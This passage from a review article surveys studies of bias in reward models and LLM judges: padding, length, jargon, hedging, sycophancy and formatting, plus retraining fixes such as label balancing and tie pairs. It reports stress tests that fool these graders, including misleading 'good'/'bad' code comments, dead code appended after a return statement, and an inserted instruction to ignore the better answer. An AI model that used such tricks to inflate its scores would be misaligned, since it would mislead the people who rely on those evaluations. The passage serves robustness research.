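| Vacuous strings such as "and true is true" | −13 to 7 | 0 to 1 |
| Comment "bad" after every line of both programs | −22 to 20 | 0 to 4 |
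| Comment "bad" in the better program, "good" in the worse | 40 to 86 | 35 to 76 |
| Rival program's code appended to each program | 31 to 78 | 17 to 49 |
| Better answer quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 to 43 | 5 to 14 |

The vacuous strings are the closest thing here to pure padding. Wu and colleagues added five phrases, drawn at random from "and true is true" and "and false is not true", to the prompt and to each answer. They drew the phrases separately each time, so the two answers did not get quite the same text. Part of any effect may also have come from the altered prompt.

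Nine of the ten models lost between 0 and 7 points of accuracy. The tenth, QRM, gained 13. Its initial accuracy was unusually low, at 71 percent, and it also improved when the researchers inserted random typing errors. The added statements that true is true can hardly help anyone judge an answer, so they probably disrupted some feature of the original texts that had been lowering QRM's accuracy.

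These small losses are weak evidence for or against dilution, because averaging in a neutral item would leave the ranking unchanged. Wu and colleagues note that some changes hardly affected accuracy but moved the raw scores drastically, and they regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound on the problem. Large movements in raw scores aren't evidence of dilution either, because both scores could fall by the same amount and leave the margin unchanged.

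The programming examples allow a more exact comparison, because in one version both programs got the same comment, the word "bad" after each line. Comments don't affect how a program runs. For eight of the ten models, accuracy changed by no more than 7 points. Of the other two, one lost 20 points and the other, QRM, gained 22.

When the better program carried the comment "bad" and the worse one "good", every model's accuracy fell by at least 35 points, and one model's fell from 96 percent to 10 percent. The models therefore respond to the comments, but adding the same comment to both programs mostly hides this because the effects on the two scores largely cancel. A human reader might take a comment that calls code good or bad as a reviewer's verdict, so it is less clearly irrelevant than a mention of an ostrich.

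Appending the other answer's program to each answer lowered accuracy almost as much. Every Python answer in RewardBench ends with a return statement, so code placed after it never runs. Both answers then contained the same two programs in opposite orders, so a model that ignored the order would be right half the time. One Skywork model's accuracy fell from 93 percent to 15, so it usually preferred the answer with the correct program at the end, where it had no effect. The model seems to give too much weight to the latest item, which was also one possible explanation for the results with coloured beads.

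Vacuous strings hardly affected the comparing models. Skywork built a scoring model and a comparing model of the same size on Llama 3.1, and with the strings added, the scoring model lost 7 points and the comparing model lost 1. With the rival answer's code appended, the scoring model lost 78 points and the comparing model lost 35. This fits the idea that seeing two answers together makes irrelevant material easier to discount, as it did for people judging sets of dinnerware. But the two models were also trained differently, and with misleading comments the comparing model lost slightly more than the scoring model, 76 points against 71.

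### Longer correct answers to maths problems

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, padded only the correct answer in each pair. They chose school mathematics because a solution can become much longer and still be right. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and context, which raised their average to 477 words.

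The researchers tested five reward models. The oldest, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, is based on the language model DeBERTa. Three of the four newer models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose training labels came mostly from other models. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
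|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

When the solutions were of similar length, the older model did no better than chance. It chose the correct solution much more often when that solution was nearly three times as long, so its apparent skill came from the added text. Some of that text was explanation, so giving the longer solution a higher score is somewhat reasonable. The four newer models' choices are harder to defend, because they preferred a wrong solution more often when the correct one was long.

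Fein and colleagues see this as overcorrection. Developers selected the newer models' training data to keep the models from rewarding length, and the models ended up penalizing it. This is plausible, but diluting a correct solution with less useful material would also lower its score, and a small language model asked to triple a solution's length may introduce mistakes or clumsy passages.

Padding the incorrect solutions too would help separate overcorrection from dilution, because a length penalty should lower a padded wrong solution's score, while dilution should raise it. The experiment did not do this. Wu and colleagues padded both answers but analysed rankings instead of margins. Neither experiment therefore measures margin shrinkage, but their designs could easily be combined to measure it.

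A reward model's scores can correlate positively with length even when the model penalizes verbosity. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized verbose mathematics, yet its scores on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. The older model's correlation was 0.61. Longer answers in the benchmark may be better on average, as they were in Lin's examination data. A developer who looked only at the correlation might try to reduce the reward for length in a model that already scores long, correct solutions too low.

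### Hedging, suggestions and drifting off topic

Fein and colleagues tested an addition of only a few words by comparing answers of the form "The answer is 42" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42". Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer caused an average drop of 22.6 percentage points in how often the models scored it above an incorrect one. The drop was 9.4 points for the older model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones.

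This experiment is more informative about dilution than the one on length because the researchers also added the hedge to incorrect answers. If the phrase diluted the answer, it should raise a wrong answer's score. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the model usually scored the hedged wrong answer below the confident one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer less than 1 percent of the time.

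This pattern is a penalty for hedging rather than dilution, because bad answers also lost points, which is inconsistent with averaging. The margin between good and bad answers could still shrink if good answers lost more. Hedging helps the reader judge how far to trust an answer, so it is not strictly irrelevant. Fein and colleagues argue that a correct answer should score best without a hedge and a wrong answer best with one, but the models mostly failed to score wrong answers higher when they were hedged. Human annotators in HH-RLHF also disliked uncertain answers, so raters and models may share this preference.

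Irrelevant text in the prompt can matter as much as irrelevant text in the answer. The reWordBench experiment quoted the better answer above the prompt and told the model to ignore it, which lowered the ten models' benchmark scores by between 3 and 43 points. The quotation may have made that answer look like a repetition of the prompt, or the instruction to ignore it may have made its content seem wrong.

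In another experiment, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an incorrect answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. The five models ranked the user's incorrect answer above the correct one in 24 to 63 percent of cases. A person might give some weight to a user's guess about an unfamiliar subject, but that justification is weak here because the models had already ranked the correct answer first.

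These additions all relate to the question in some way. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested less relevant text by making answers drift off topic. They had a language model expand good answers to ordinary requests for help while staying on the subject. The model then wrote a shorter version of each expanded answer and a long version that wandered. For a question about why the Kardashians are so famous, the wandering answer covered their television show and businesses, but then turned to the question of how social media has changed people's relationship with celebrities.

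In 50 percent of cases, a conventionally trained reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the long answer that stayed on topic to the one that wandered. A smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, did so in only 39.8 percent. Neither result resembles the behaviour of the Community Alignment annotators who marked down off-topic remarks about sustainability, though the digressions here were mild and some readers might find them interesting.

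When Lu and colleagues compared long and short answers that both stayed on topic, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored 24.6 percent. They call this score accuracy but don't define which length counts as correct, so it shows that the model usually preferred one length but not which one. A model they had trained to pay more attention to the prompt scored 48.0 percent, which indicates almost no preference for either length. When only one answer stayed on topic, this second model preferred it 64.2 percent of the time.

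### Unequal scores for equally good answers

A reward model can also score two correct answers differently when no irrelevant text has been inserted. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. One Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win. The model may have responded to how famous the players are, which is irrelevant to the question.

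The study measured how often reward models give different scores to answers of equal quality, using a part of RewardBench 2 in which prompts have several correct answers. It treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. Two scores counted as tied if they differed by no more than a tenth of the normalized spread of scores for that prompt. Four widely used reward models scored the better answer clearly higher in 93 to 99 percent of pairs that differed in quality, but gave tied scores to only 35 to 45 percent of pairs that were equally good or equally bad.

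A simple calculation explains how a model can be so good at one task and so poor at the other. Suppose quality comes in steps and each step adds s points to the score. Irrelevant features then add a random amount between −s/2 and s/2, with every value equally likely. An answer that is one step better always stays ahead, because the irrelevant features can never make up a whole step. For two answers of equal quality, however,

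$$P(\text{scores differ by more than } \varepsilon s) = (1 - \varepsilon)^2$$

When ε is 0.1, the scores differ by more than a tenth of a step 81 percent of the time, even though ranking accuracy is perfect. In such a model, padding could change the gap between two answers by almost a full step without reversing a correct ranking. Real reward models make ranking errors, so they do not fit this description exactly, but it shows how biased a model can be while still scoring high on a benchmark.

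This sensitivity also makes the experiments with inserted text harder to interpret. If adding one sentence changes a score, the model may penalize irrelevant material, or it may respond to almost any change of wording. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased prompts and answers without intending to add anything, most of their models lost between 8 and 16 points of ranking accuracy, more than the same models lost when the researchers added vacuous strings. Some paraphrases may have altered the meaning slightly, however. A test for dilution would therefore need many different irrelevant sentences and a comparison with harmless rewording, to distinguish a consistent loss of margin from the model's ordinary fluctuations.

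## Studies that show the same altered answers to people and models

To test whether people and reward models react alike to irrelevant content, Bharadwaj and colleagues showed both the same altered answers. They tested five features. People and reward models agreed about lists, but people usually chose the shorter of two answers, while the models tended to prefer the longer one. People also disliked jargon, but the models on average did not.

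### One set of pairs for raters and models

For length, list formatting and jargon, the researchers used 100 one-sentence questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. As in RATE, the researchers compared the two rewrites.

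Three people judged each pair. For every feature except vagueness, these raters were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. They chose an answer or declared a tie and had to justify their decision in writing. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs, although they knew what the study was testing. The models were four reward models trained on the Skywork collection and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

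The study used two measures:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version in pair i and 0 otherwise. A reward model prefers the version it gives the higher score. $h_i$ is defined the same way for the raters' majority choice. The skew rate is how often the model or the majority picks the exaggerated version, and the miscalibration rate is how often the two disagree. Suppose that, out of four pairs, the model picks the exaggerated version only in the first two and the majority picks it only in the last two. Both have a skew rate of 50 percent, but they disagree on every pair, so the miscalibration rate is 100 percent.

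| Exaggerated feature | Raters chose it | Reward models chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and similar structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less often | 40.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | at most 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | probably under 25% | about 61% | over 50% |

The miscalibration limit for length and the raters' figure for vagueness are derived from averages in the paper, including an overall miscalibration rate of 39.4 percent. The percentages appear to leave out pairs without a clear majority, since 33.7 percent is 30 of 89 pairs and 20.9 percent is 19 of 91.

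The miscalibration rates need to be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. If the reward models had picked the jargon version 47.5 percent of the time regardless of what raters preferred, they would have disagreed with the majority of raters on about 49 percent of pairs. The actual rate was slightly higher, so knowing the raters' choice did not help predict the models'. For lists, the expected rate was 19 percent and the actual rate was 12.6 percent. Most of the agreement on lists comes from raters and models both choosing them nearly every time.

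In the sycophancy test, raters and reward models chose the agreeable answer about equally often but disagreed on two pairs in five, so a similar overall skew does not mean they made the same choices. The LLM judges preferred the agreeable answer much more often, roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

### Do the models exaggerate a human preference?

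Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify slight imbalances in their training data. As part of their evidence, they correlated how strongly an answer shows a feature with whether a person or model prefers it. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, although the paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices. The averages combine features that people liked, such as lists, with features they disliked.

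A gap in skew is weak evidence of amplification, because skew depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the margin. Suppose a rater chooses the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7 percent of the time, and a reward model learns this preference exactly. The model then scores the longer answer 0.23 higher, since σ(0.23) = 0.557. This margin is small but positive in every pair, so the model's skew is 100 percent.

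The human figure is a majority vote. If three raters decide independently, and each chooses the longer answer with probability p, the majority chooses it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This is 58.5 percent when p is 0.557. The model and the raters would therefore differ by more than 40 points even if the model had copied the raters' preference perfectly. Real pairs also differ in other ways that make some margins negative, so a faithful model's skew would usually be below 100 percent.

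Exaggerating the raters' preference cannot reverse it. If raters choose the longer answer less than half the time, a model that has learned their preference gives length a negative margin and picks the shorter answer. In the length results, raters favored shorter answers and the reward models favored longer ones, so the models can't simply have exaggerated the preference of raters like these. The jargon result is different because the models' 47.5 percent is too close to half to count as a preference for jargon. The models only lack the raters' bias against it.

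The models did not learn from these raters, however. To look for the source of the biases, the researchers counted features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer was structured as a list, it won 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4 percent. People labelled only about 17 percent of the original collection, so if the sample was representative, these counts mainly describe what other models preferred.

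The new raters' choices differ from these labels on jargon. The answer with more jargon won slightly more than half of the comparisons in the training data but only a fifth of those in the experiment. The models that supplied most of the labels may have been more tolerant of jargon than people are. Technical answers in the training data may also have been more accurate, which would give jargon an advantage that the experiment was designed to remove.

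Neither count shows that the models amplified the human preference. A model that had exactly learned a 65.5 percent preference for lists, or a 54.4 percent preference for jargon, would score the preferred version higher in every otherwise equal pair. The actual models did so 89.5 percent of the time for lists and less than half the time for jargon. A better test would compare the margins between scores. A 65.5 percent preference corresponds to a margin of 0.64, so a model that added 2 points for a list would clearly be exaggerating the preference.

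The models' preference for length is harder to trace to the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the correlation between an answer's length and its winning was about the same in the training sample as among their own raters. If the labels did not favour length either, the models' preference must come from something else, perhaps the language models they were built from or some feature that tends to accompany length.

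### How much weight the raters' choices can bear

With 100 pairs, sampling error is about 10 points either way, which is too small to explain the gaps between raters and reward models of 26 points on length and 27 on jargon. But the reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time, only about 10 points above an even split, so the raters' preference for short answers is better established than the models' preference for long ones.

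Raters often disagreed with each other about length. The paper's agreement scores imply that all three chose the same answer in only 14 of the 89 length pairs, compared with 29 of 91 for jargon and 40 of 95 for lists. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, but these raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The preference for short answers seems to be a modest tendency over many pairs rather than a strong reaction to padding. This also limits how well any model could match the majority. A model that always picked the shorter answer would still have disagreed with the majority on 33.7 percent of pairs.

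The instructions may also have influenced the results. The researchers told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which could have made them favor the lists. They also warned that they would not accept submissions without careful justifications. People who have to write down a reason may judge padding more harshly, because repetition is an easy reason to give. But in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, people who expected to explain themselves were more susceptible to dilution, so the requirement could just as easily have increased a human bias as reduced one.

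GPT-4o wrote both versions, so the pairs may not resemble the differences between answers that raters usually see. The instruction for the jargon version asked for terminology suited to a technically proficient audience, and the one for the plain version asked for language that a non-expert could easily follow. Crowdworkers had good reason to prefer the plain version because it was written for people like themselves, but a reward model has no information about who is asking. The printed instruction for the second rewrite in the list-formatting part concerns flattery, apparently because of a copying error, so other researchers cannot repeat that part exactly.

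### The raters compared with the psychology

The length heuristic predicts that people who know or care little about a topic will favour a longer answer. The reward models tended to favour longer answers, but these raters preferred shorter ones. Having to explain their choices made the raters read carefully, which should weaken the heuristic, but that would make them indifferent to length, not averse to it. Dilution or a fair penalty for wasting the reader's time could explain the aversion. Testing padded versions of poor answers would help separate these explanations, but GPT-4o's answers to simple questions were presumably mostly good.

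Processing fluency predicts the dislike of jargon. The evidence here is stronger than Oppenheimer's borderline results, since 72 of 91 majorities chose the plain version. The dislike also fits Cruz and Lombrozo's results, because jargon has no gap to fill in an answer that is already complete. Fluency may also favor lists, which are easy to scan, but the psychological experiments did not test them.

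### Formatting, wording and attached notes

A smaller comparison of formatting gave a different result for people. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed 30 pairs to two annotators, one of them Soumik, and to five LLM judges. Each pair presented the same content once with headings, bullet points and bold text and once as plain prose. The annotators chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time. The rates for the LLM judges were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 73 percent for Llama 3.3 and 53 percent for GPT-4o.

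Soumik interprets the large gaps as bias, because readers do not share the judges' preference. But a judge that had learned the human preference of 57 percent exactly would still choose the formatted version every time if it always gave its favoured answer. The human figure is also very uncertain, because the two annotators agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs and the margin of error is about 13 points, so people may have had no preference.

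The 57 percent figure is harder to reconcile with the 89.5 percent in the larger study. Majority voting accounts for part of the difference, since if individual raters chose lists about 80 percent of the time, the majority would choose them roughly 90 percent of the time. The types of question may account for some of the rest, because Soumik included creative writing, where formatting is less useful and the LLM judges' preference for it was also weaker.

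The LLM judges disagreed on whether to favor longer or shorter answers. Soumik had them compare answers averaging 64 words with expanded versions averaging 178. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer more often, by 44 and 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one more often, by 4 and 12 points. No people judged these pairs, so the results do not show which model was closest to human preferences.

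In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made much smaller changes to wording. One original answer explains that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is probably in a forest. A wordier version adds phrases such as "Looking carefully at the passage", and a terse version cuts the explanation to a few short sentences. Other changes kept the answer's wording but attached a note, for instance that most previous reviewers had disliked it.

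Computer science graduate students compared altered answers with the originals. Each type of change had 250 pairs, and each pair had three raters. The students rated overall quality from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equal. The table compares their average rating with the change in score from one LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which graded answers from 1 to 10.

| Change | LLM judge, version meant to look better | LLM judge, version meant to look worse | Human rating |
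|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier or terser phrasing | +0.16 | −0.60 | 2.94 |
| Scholarly or emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 | 2.97 |
| Note on earlier reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 | 2.97 |
| Invented source, or "citation needed" | +0.02 | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| Note on the author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 | 2.98 |
| Note that the answer was revised, or unreviewed | +0.77 | −0.57 | 2.99 |

The human ratings are all close to equal, and statistical tests ruled out an average difference of 0.3 points or more. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge overreacts to content that does not affect quality. Six other LLM judges also scored the unfavourable versions lower, by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, with GPT-4.1 the least affected.

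The human and judge results are not fully comparable. The human check does not specify whether the raters saw wordier answers, terser ones or a mixture. If they saw a mixture, a preference for longer answers would raise some ratings and lower others, leaving the average near 3. The terse versions may also have lost useful explanation, which would justify part of the judge's penalty.

The task also differed, because the students saw the altered answer next to the original, while the judge graded one answer alone. Anyone comparing two answers that differ only by a note can see that the quality is the same, but a student who saw only the answer with a note about dissatisfied reviewers might well have marked it down. Hsee found this kind of difference between judging one option and comparing two in experiments with dinnerware, so the gap here could come from the task instead of the judge.

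With that caution, the judge's reactions to phrasing went in the direction the length heuristic predicts, while the students were nearly neutral. The scholarly versions used phrases such as "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", which fluency theory predicts people will dislike. The students' average for changes of tone was slightly below 3, but the difference was too small to support that prediction.

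### Safety ratings and spoken answers

Length should matter less when judging which answer is safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 LLM judges and 2,303 pairs of answers to requests about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. Three trained annotators judged each original pair, and the LLM judges agreed with the majority of annotators 62 to 71 percent of the time.

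The researchers then had each LLM judge compare an answer with an altered copy of itself. They subtracted the percentage of choices for the original from the percentage for the altered copy, so zero means no bias. Results for wordier copies ranged from −25 to +8, and seven of the 11 judges favoured the original. When the researchers lengthened all of one model's answers in ordinary comparisons with another model's, the first model's win rate changed by less than 2.5 points. Eight of the judges stayed within 5 points of zero when the altered copy ended with an offer of further help, which is clearly irrelevant to safety. An opening apology had far larger effects, up to +97 for GPT-4 Turbo, even when the harmful answer followed immediately.

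The annotators never saw the altered copies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assumed that a person would call each pair a tie, which is reasonable for the closing offer but less certain for the rewording. In their example, the original misinformation calls the evidence clear and the wordier copy calls it irrefutable, so marking down the copy for its stronger claim would be sensible. The results show that LLM judges do not always favour length, but they do not measure whether the judges differ from people.

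Judges that agreed more often with the annotators were not reliably more resistant to such changes. One reason may be that surface features predict many human choices. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a predictor that used only the answers' surface form reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used test for LLM judges. A judge can therefore match people fairly often without responding to the same content as they do.

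The same study tested whether judges notice edits that matter, since a judge that ignores padding may also ignore important changes. Human annotators decided which edits made a scientific claim go further beyond its evidence, such as extending a result from one river basin to all basins. At a setting where seven LLM judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that people considered important.

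Audio models also seem to favour longer answers. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted Chatbot Arena conversations into speech and looked at pairs of answers that the original voters had called a tie. When one answer was at least five tokens longer, every model they tested chose it significantly more often than the shorter one, although they had instructed the models not to let length influence them.

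If voters favour length, a tie between a long answer and a short one suggests that the long one was otherwise slightly worse. A model that still prefers the long answer would then be weighting length more heavily than the voters did. But ties are noisy judgments, and some of the longer answers may have been better. The voters also read the answers instead of hearing them, and a listener might have less patience with a long answer because speech is harder to skim. The prompt told the models to declare ties sparingly, so they often had to choose one answer where the voters had declared a tie.

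### Dilution

None of these experiments padded both good and bad answers and showed them to both people and models, so none tests whether the two share the dilution effect. The closest evidence is about models only. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) examined how five language models judge whether a medical case contains enough information to settle a question. Irrelevant text did not change the correct answer, but without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tended to pick the case with irrelevant text as the one that could not be settled. Adding a relevant fact had the opposite effect.

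This resembles the bead experiments, where people became less confident after seeing evidence that cancelled out. The irrelevant text averaged only about eight tokens. Reasoning greatly reduced its effect, although Claude Opus 4.5 was still somewhat affected when the text made the case two or four times as long. By contrast, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that completely irrelevant material alongside a request hardly changed most safety judges' performance, though stable overall performance could hide individual verdicts that changed in opposite directions.

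## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

Showing people and models the same answers can reveal that both favour lists, but not why the models do. To find out whether preference labels cause a bias, researchers can change the labels, train a new reward model and see whether the bias changes. They can also keep the same reward model, adjust its scores for length and see what an assistant learns from the adjusted scores.

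### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Suppose again that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55.7 percent of the time, and that a reward model learns this preference exactly. The longer answer then has a margin of $m = \ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.229$. Dividing the earlier formula for a fully trained assistant, applied to the long answer, by the same formula for the short one gives the assistant's new odds, where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model:

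$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})} \times e^{m/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the last factor is $e^{2.29}$, or about 9.9, so an assistant that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the long one 91 percent of the time.

The raters' odds of choosing the long answer are 0.557 / 0.443, or 1.26, and the last factor is 1.26 raised to the power 1/β. Training with β at 1 would therefore reproduce the raters' 55.7 percent. The assistant would choose the long answer 61 percent of the time with β at 0.5, and 99.7 percent of the time with β at 0.04. The reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly in all of these cases, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the second stage of training.

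That stage also exaggerates useful preferences. If raters choose the accurate one of two otherwise equal answers 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and a β of 0.1 multiplies the assistant's odds of giving the accurate answer over the other by 4 to the tenth power, about a million. A slight preference for length therefore matters most when two answers are otherwise equally good, as a plain answer and its padded version often are.

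The calculation assumes that training reaches its theoretical end point, although developers usually stop earlier. It also assumes that the 55.7 percent describes equally good answers, but the figure comes from a real dataset in which the longer answers may have been better.

### Balancing the labels for length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of whether labels cause a length bias. The test used three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to questions and human raters' choices between them. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum determine the better answer. RLCD's labels are automatic. A language model wrote one answer under a prompt for helpfulness and another under a prompt for unhelpfulness, and the first counted as the winner.

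The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, starting each time from Llama-7B. They then had each reward model score sets of eight answers to the same question and calculated the correlation between score and length. To test whether the labels caused the correlation, they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. For example, if the winner was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus pairs.

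| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Accuracy, before and after balancing | Correlation of score with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 55.7% | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack (forum upvotes) | 59.6% | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD (automatic) | 63.1% | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

The Stack data, which comes from forum votes, provides the best evidence that labels cause the bias. After the data was balanced for length, the correlation between length and reward almost disappeared, but the reward model still ranked answers clearly better than chance. An assistant trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for one trained with the ordinary reward model and 203 before training with either. Language models used in place of human judges preferred the assistant with shorter answers 57 percent of the time. However,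 forum users upvote answers for many reasons, and paid raters following instructions may respond differently to length.

The WebGPT result is harder to interpret, even though its labels come from raters. The balanced model's accuracy was 52.6 percent, barely better than chance, and a model that had learned nothing would show no length bias either. Balancing also left fewer pairs to train on.

On RLCD, the model kept its length bias even after the labels no longer favoured longer answers overall. Helpful answers may still have been longer for some kinds of question and shorter for others, and balancing across the whole dataset would not remove that pattern. The model may also have learned to reward something that tends to make answers longer, such as an extra suggestion. No rater compared these answers, so the remaining bias did not come from raters' choices in this dataset.

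WebGPT's reward model scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, while its labels favored the longer answer 55.7 percent of the time. This does not necessarily mean that the model exaggerated the labels' preference for longer answers, because the correlation also depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. If length and everything else each make scores vary by 0.1, the correlation is 0.71, and it is the same if each makes them vary by 10. The WebGPT model had learned little about quality, so even a small bonus for length could account for most of the variation in its scores.

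Singhal and colleagues looked for an explanation in individual training pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one after every pass through the data except the first, then averaged the differences. Most averages were near zero, so the models hardly distinguished between the two answers. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs that a model got confidently right and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on a small set of "easy" pairs in which length correctly predicts the preferred answer.

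The average leaves out the first pass, so it cannot show whether models learn these pairs first. The pattern is also partly circular, since any model that rewards length will be confident when the longer answer wins. A more direct test gave the explanation limited support. When the researchers trained new models on roughly the half of the pairs with lower model confidence, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

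Adding training pairs worked better than removing them. Each added pair ranked the losing answer to one question above the winning answer to a different question. For a question about eggs, for example, "about three minutes" should beat a good answer about passports. This halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT to 0.35 and slightly raised accuracy, to 62.5 percent. The original labels still favoured length as much as before, but the model relied on length less once it had more evidence about relevance, so those labels alone did not determine the size of the bias.

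The biases carried over to assistants. Training with the ordinary WebGPT reward model lengthened answers from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. Tripling the drift penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, which fits the formula above, but barely changed the length of answers on the other two datasets.

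### Making the biased answer lose

Whereas balancing removes the pattern in the training data that teaches a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples of the opposite pattern. They found training pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The wrong egg answer, "About three minutes", might become "Maintain immersion for approximately 180 seconds", and it would still lose to the correct one. They mixed these counterfactual pairs with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and used the mix to fine-tune their Skywork-trained reward models.

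The models' average miscalibration rate, which is how often they disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by 3.4 for length, where it had less room to fall because the raters were divided. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The disagreement grew for two features, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for agreement with the user. The researchers call this overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models chose lists exactly as often as people did and chose answers that agreed with the user slightly less often, so lowering either rate moved the models away from the raters' choices.

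The method makes overcorrection likely because the added feature appears only in losing answers. A model can fit such pairs by penalizing all jargon, even in a good answer to an expert. It would need some pairs in which the winner contains jargon, or pairs labelled as ties, to learn that jargon makes no difference. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar procedure for biases found by an automated search. A language model checks that the original winner is still better and that only the rewritten loser has the bias. This makes the pairs cleaner, but a model can still fit them by penalizing the feature everywhere.

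Retraining is weaker evidence than balancing about what causes a bias. It shows that new labels can change a bias, but they might do so just as easily whether the bias came from pretraining or from the old labels. The new labels also came from the researchers' assumption that the altered answer should lose, not from people's judgments, and for lists their own raters would often have disagreed.

### Teaching a model which differences to ignore

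Ordinary preference pairs contain a winner and a loser, so they provide little direct evidence that a difference does not matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that adds such evidence. A language model lists the qualities that should count for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. These rewrites form new pairs with a clear winner. Crome also attaches existing pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels them as ties. For example, the plain egg answer and the padded one are equally useless to someone asking how to renew a passport.

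For a tie, the training penalty is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A model that always gives longer answers a bonus will therefore do badly on these pairs, even though nobody has told it that length is the problem.

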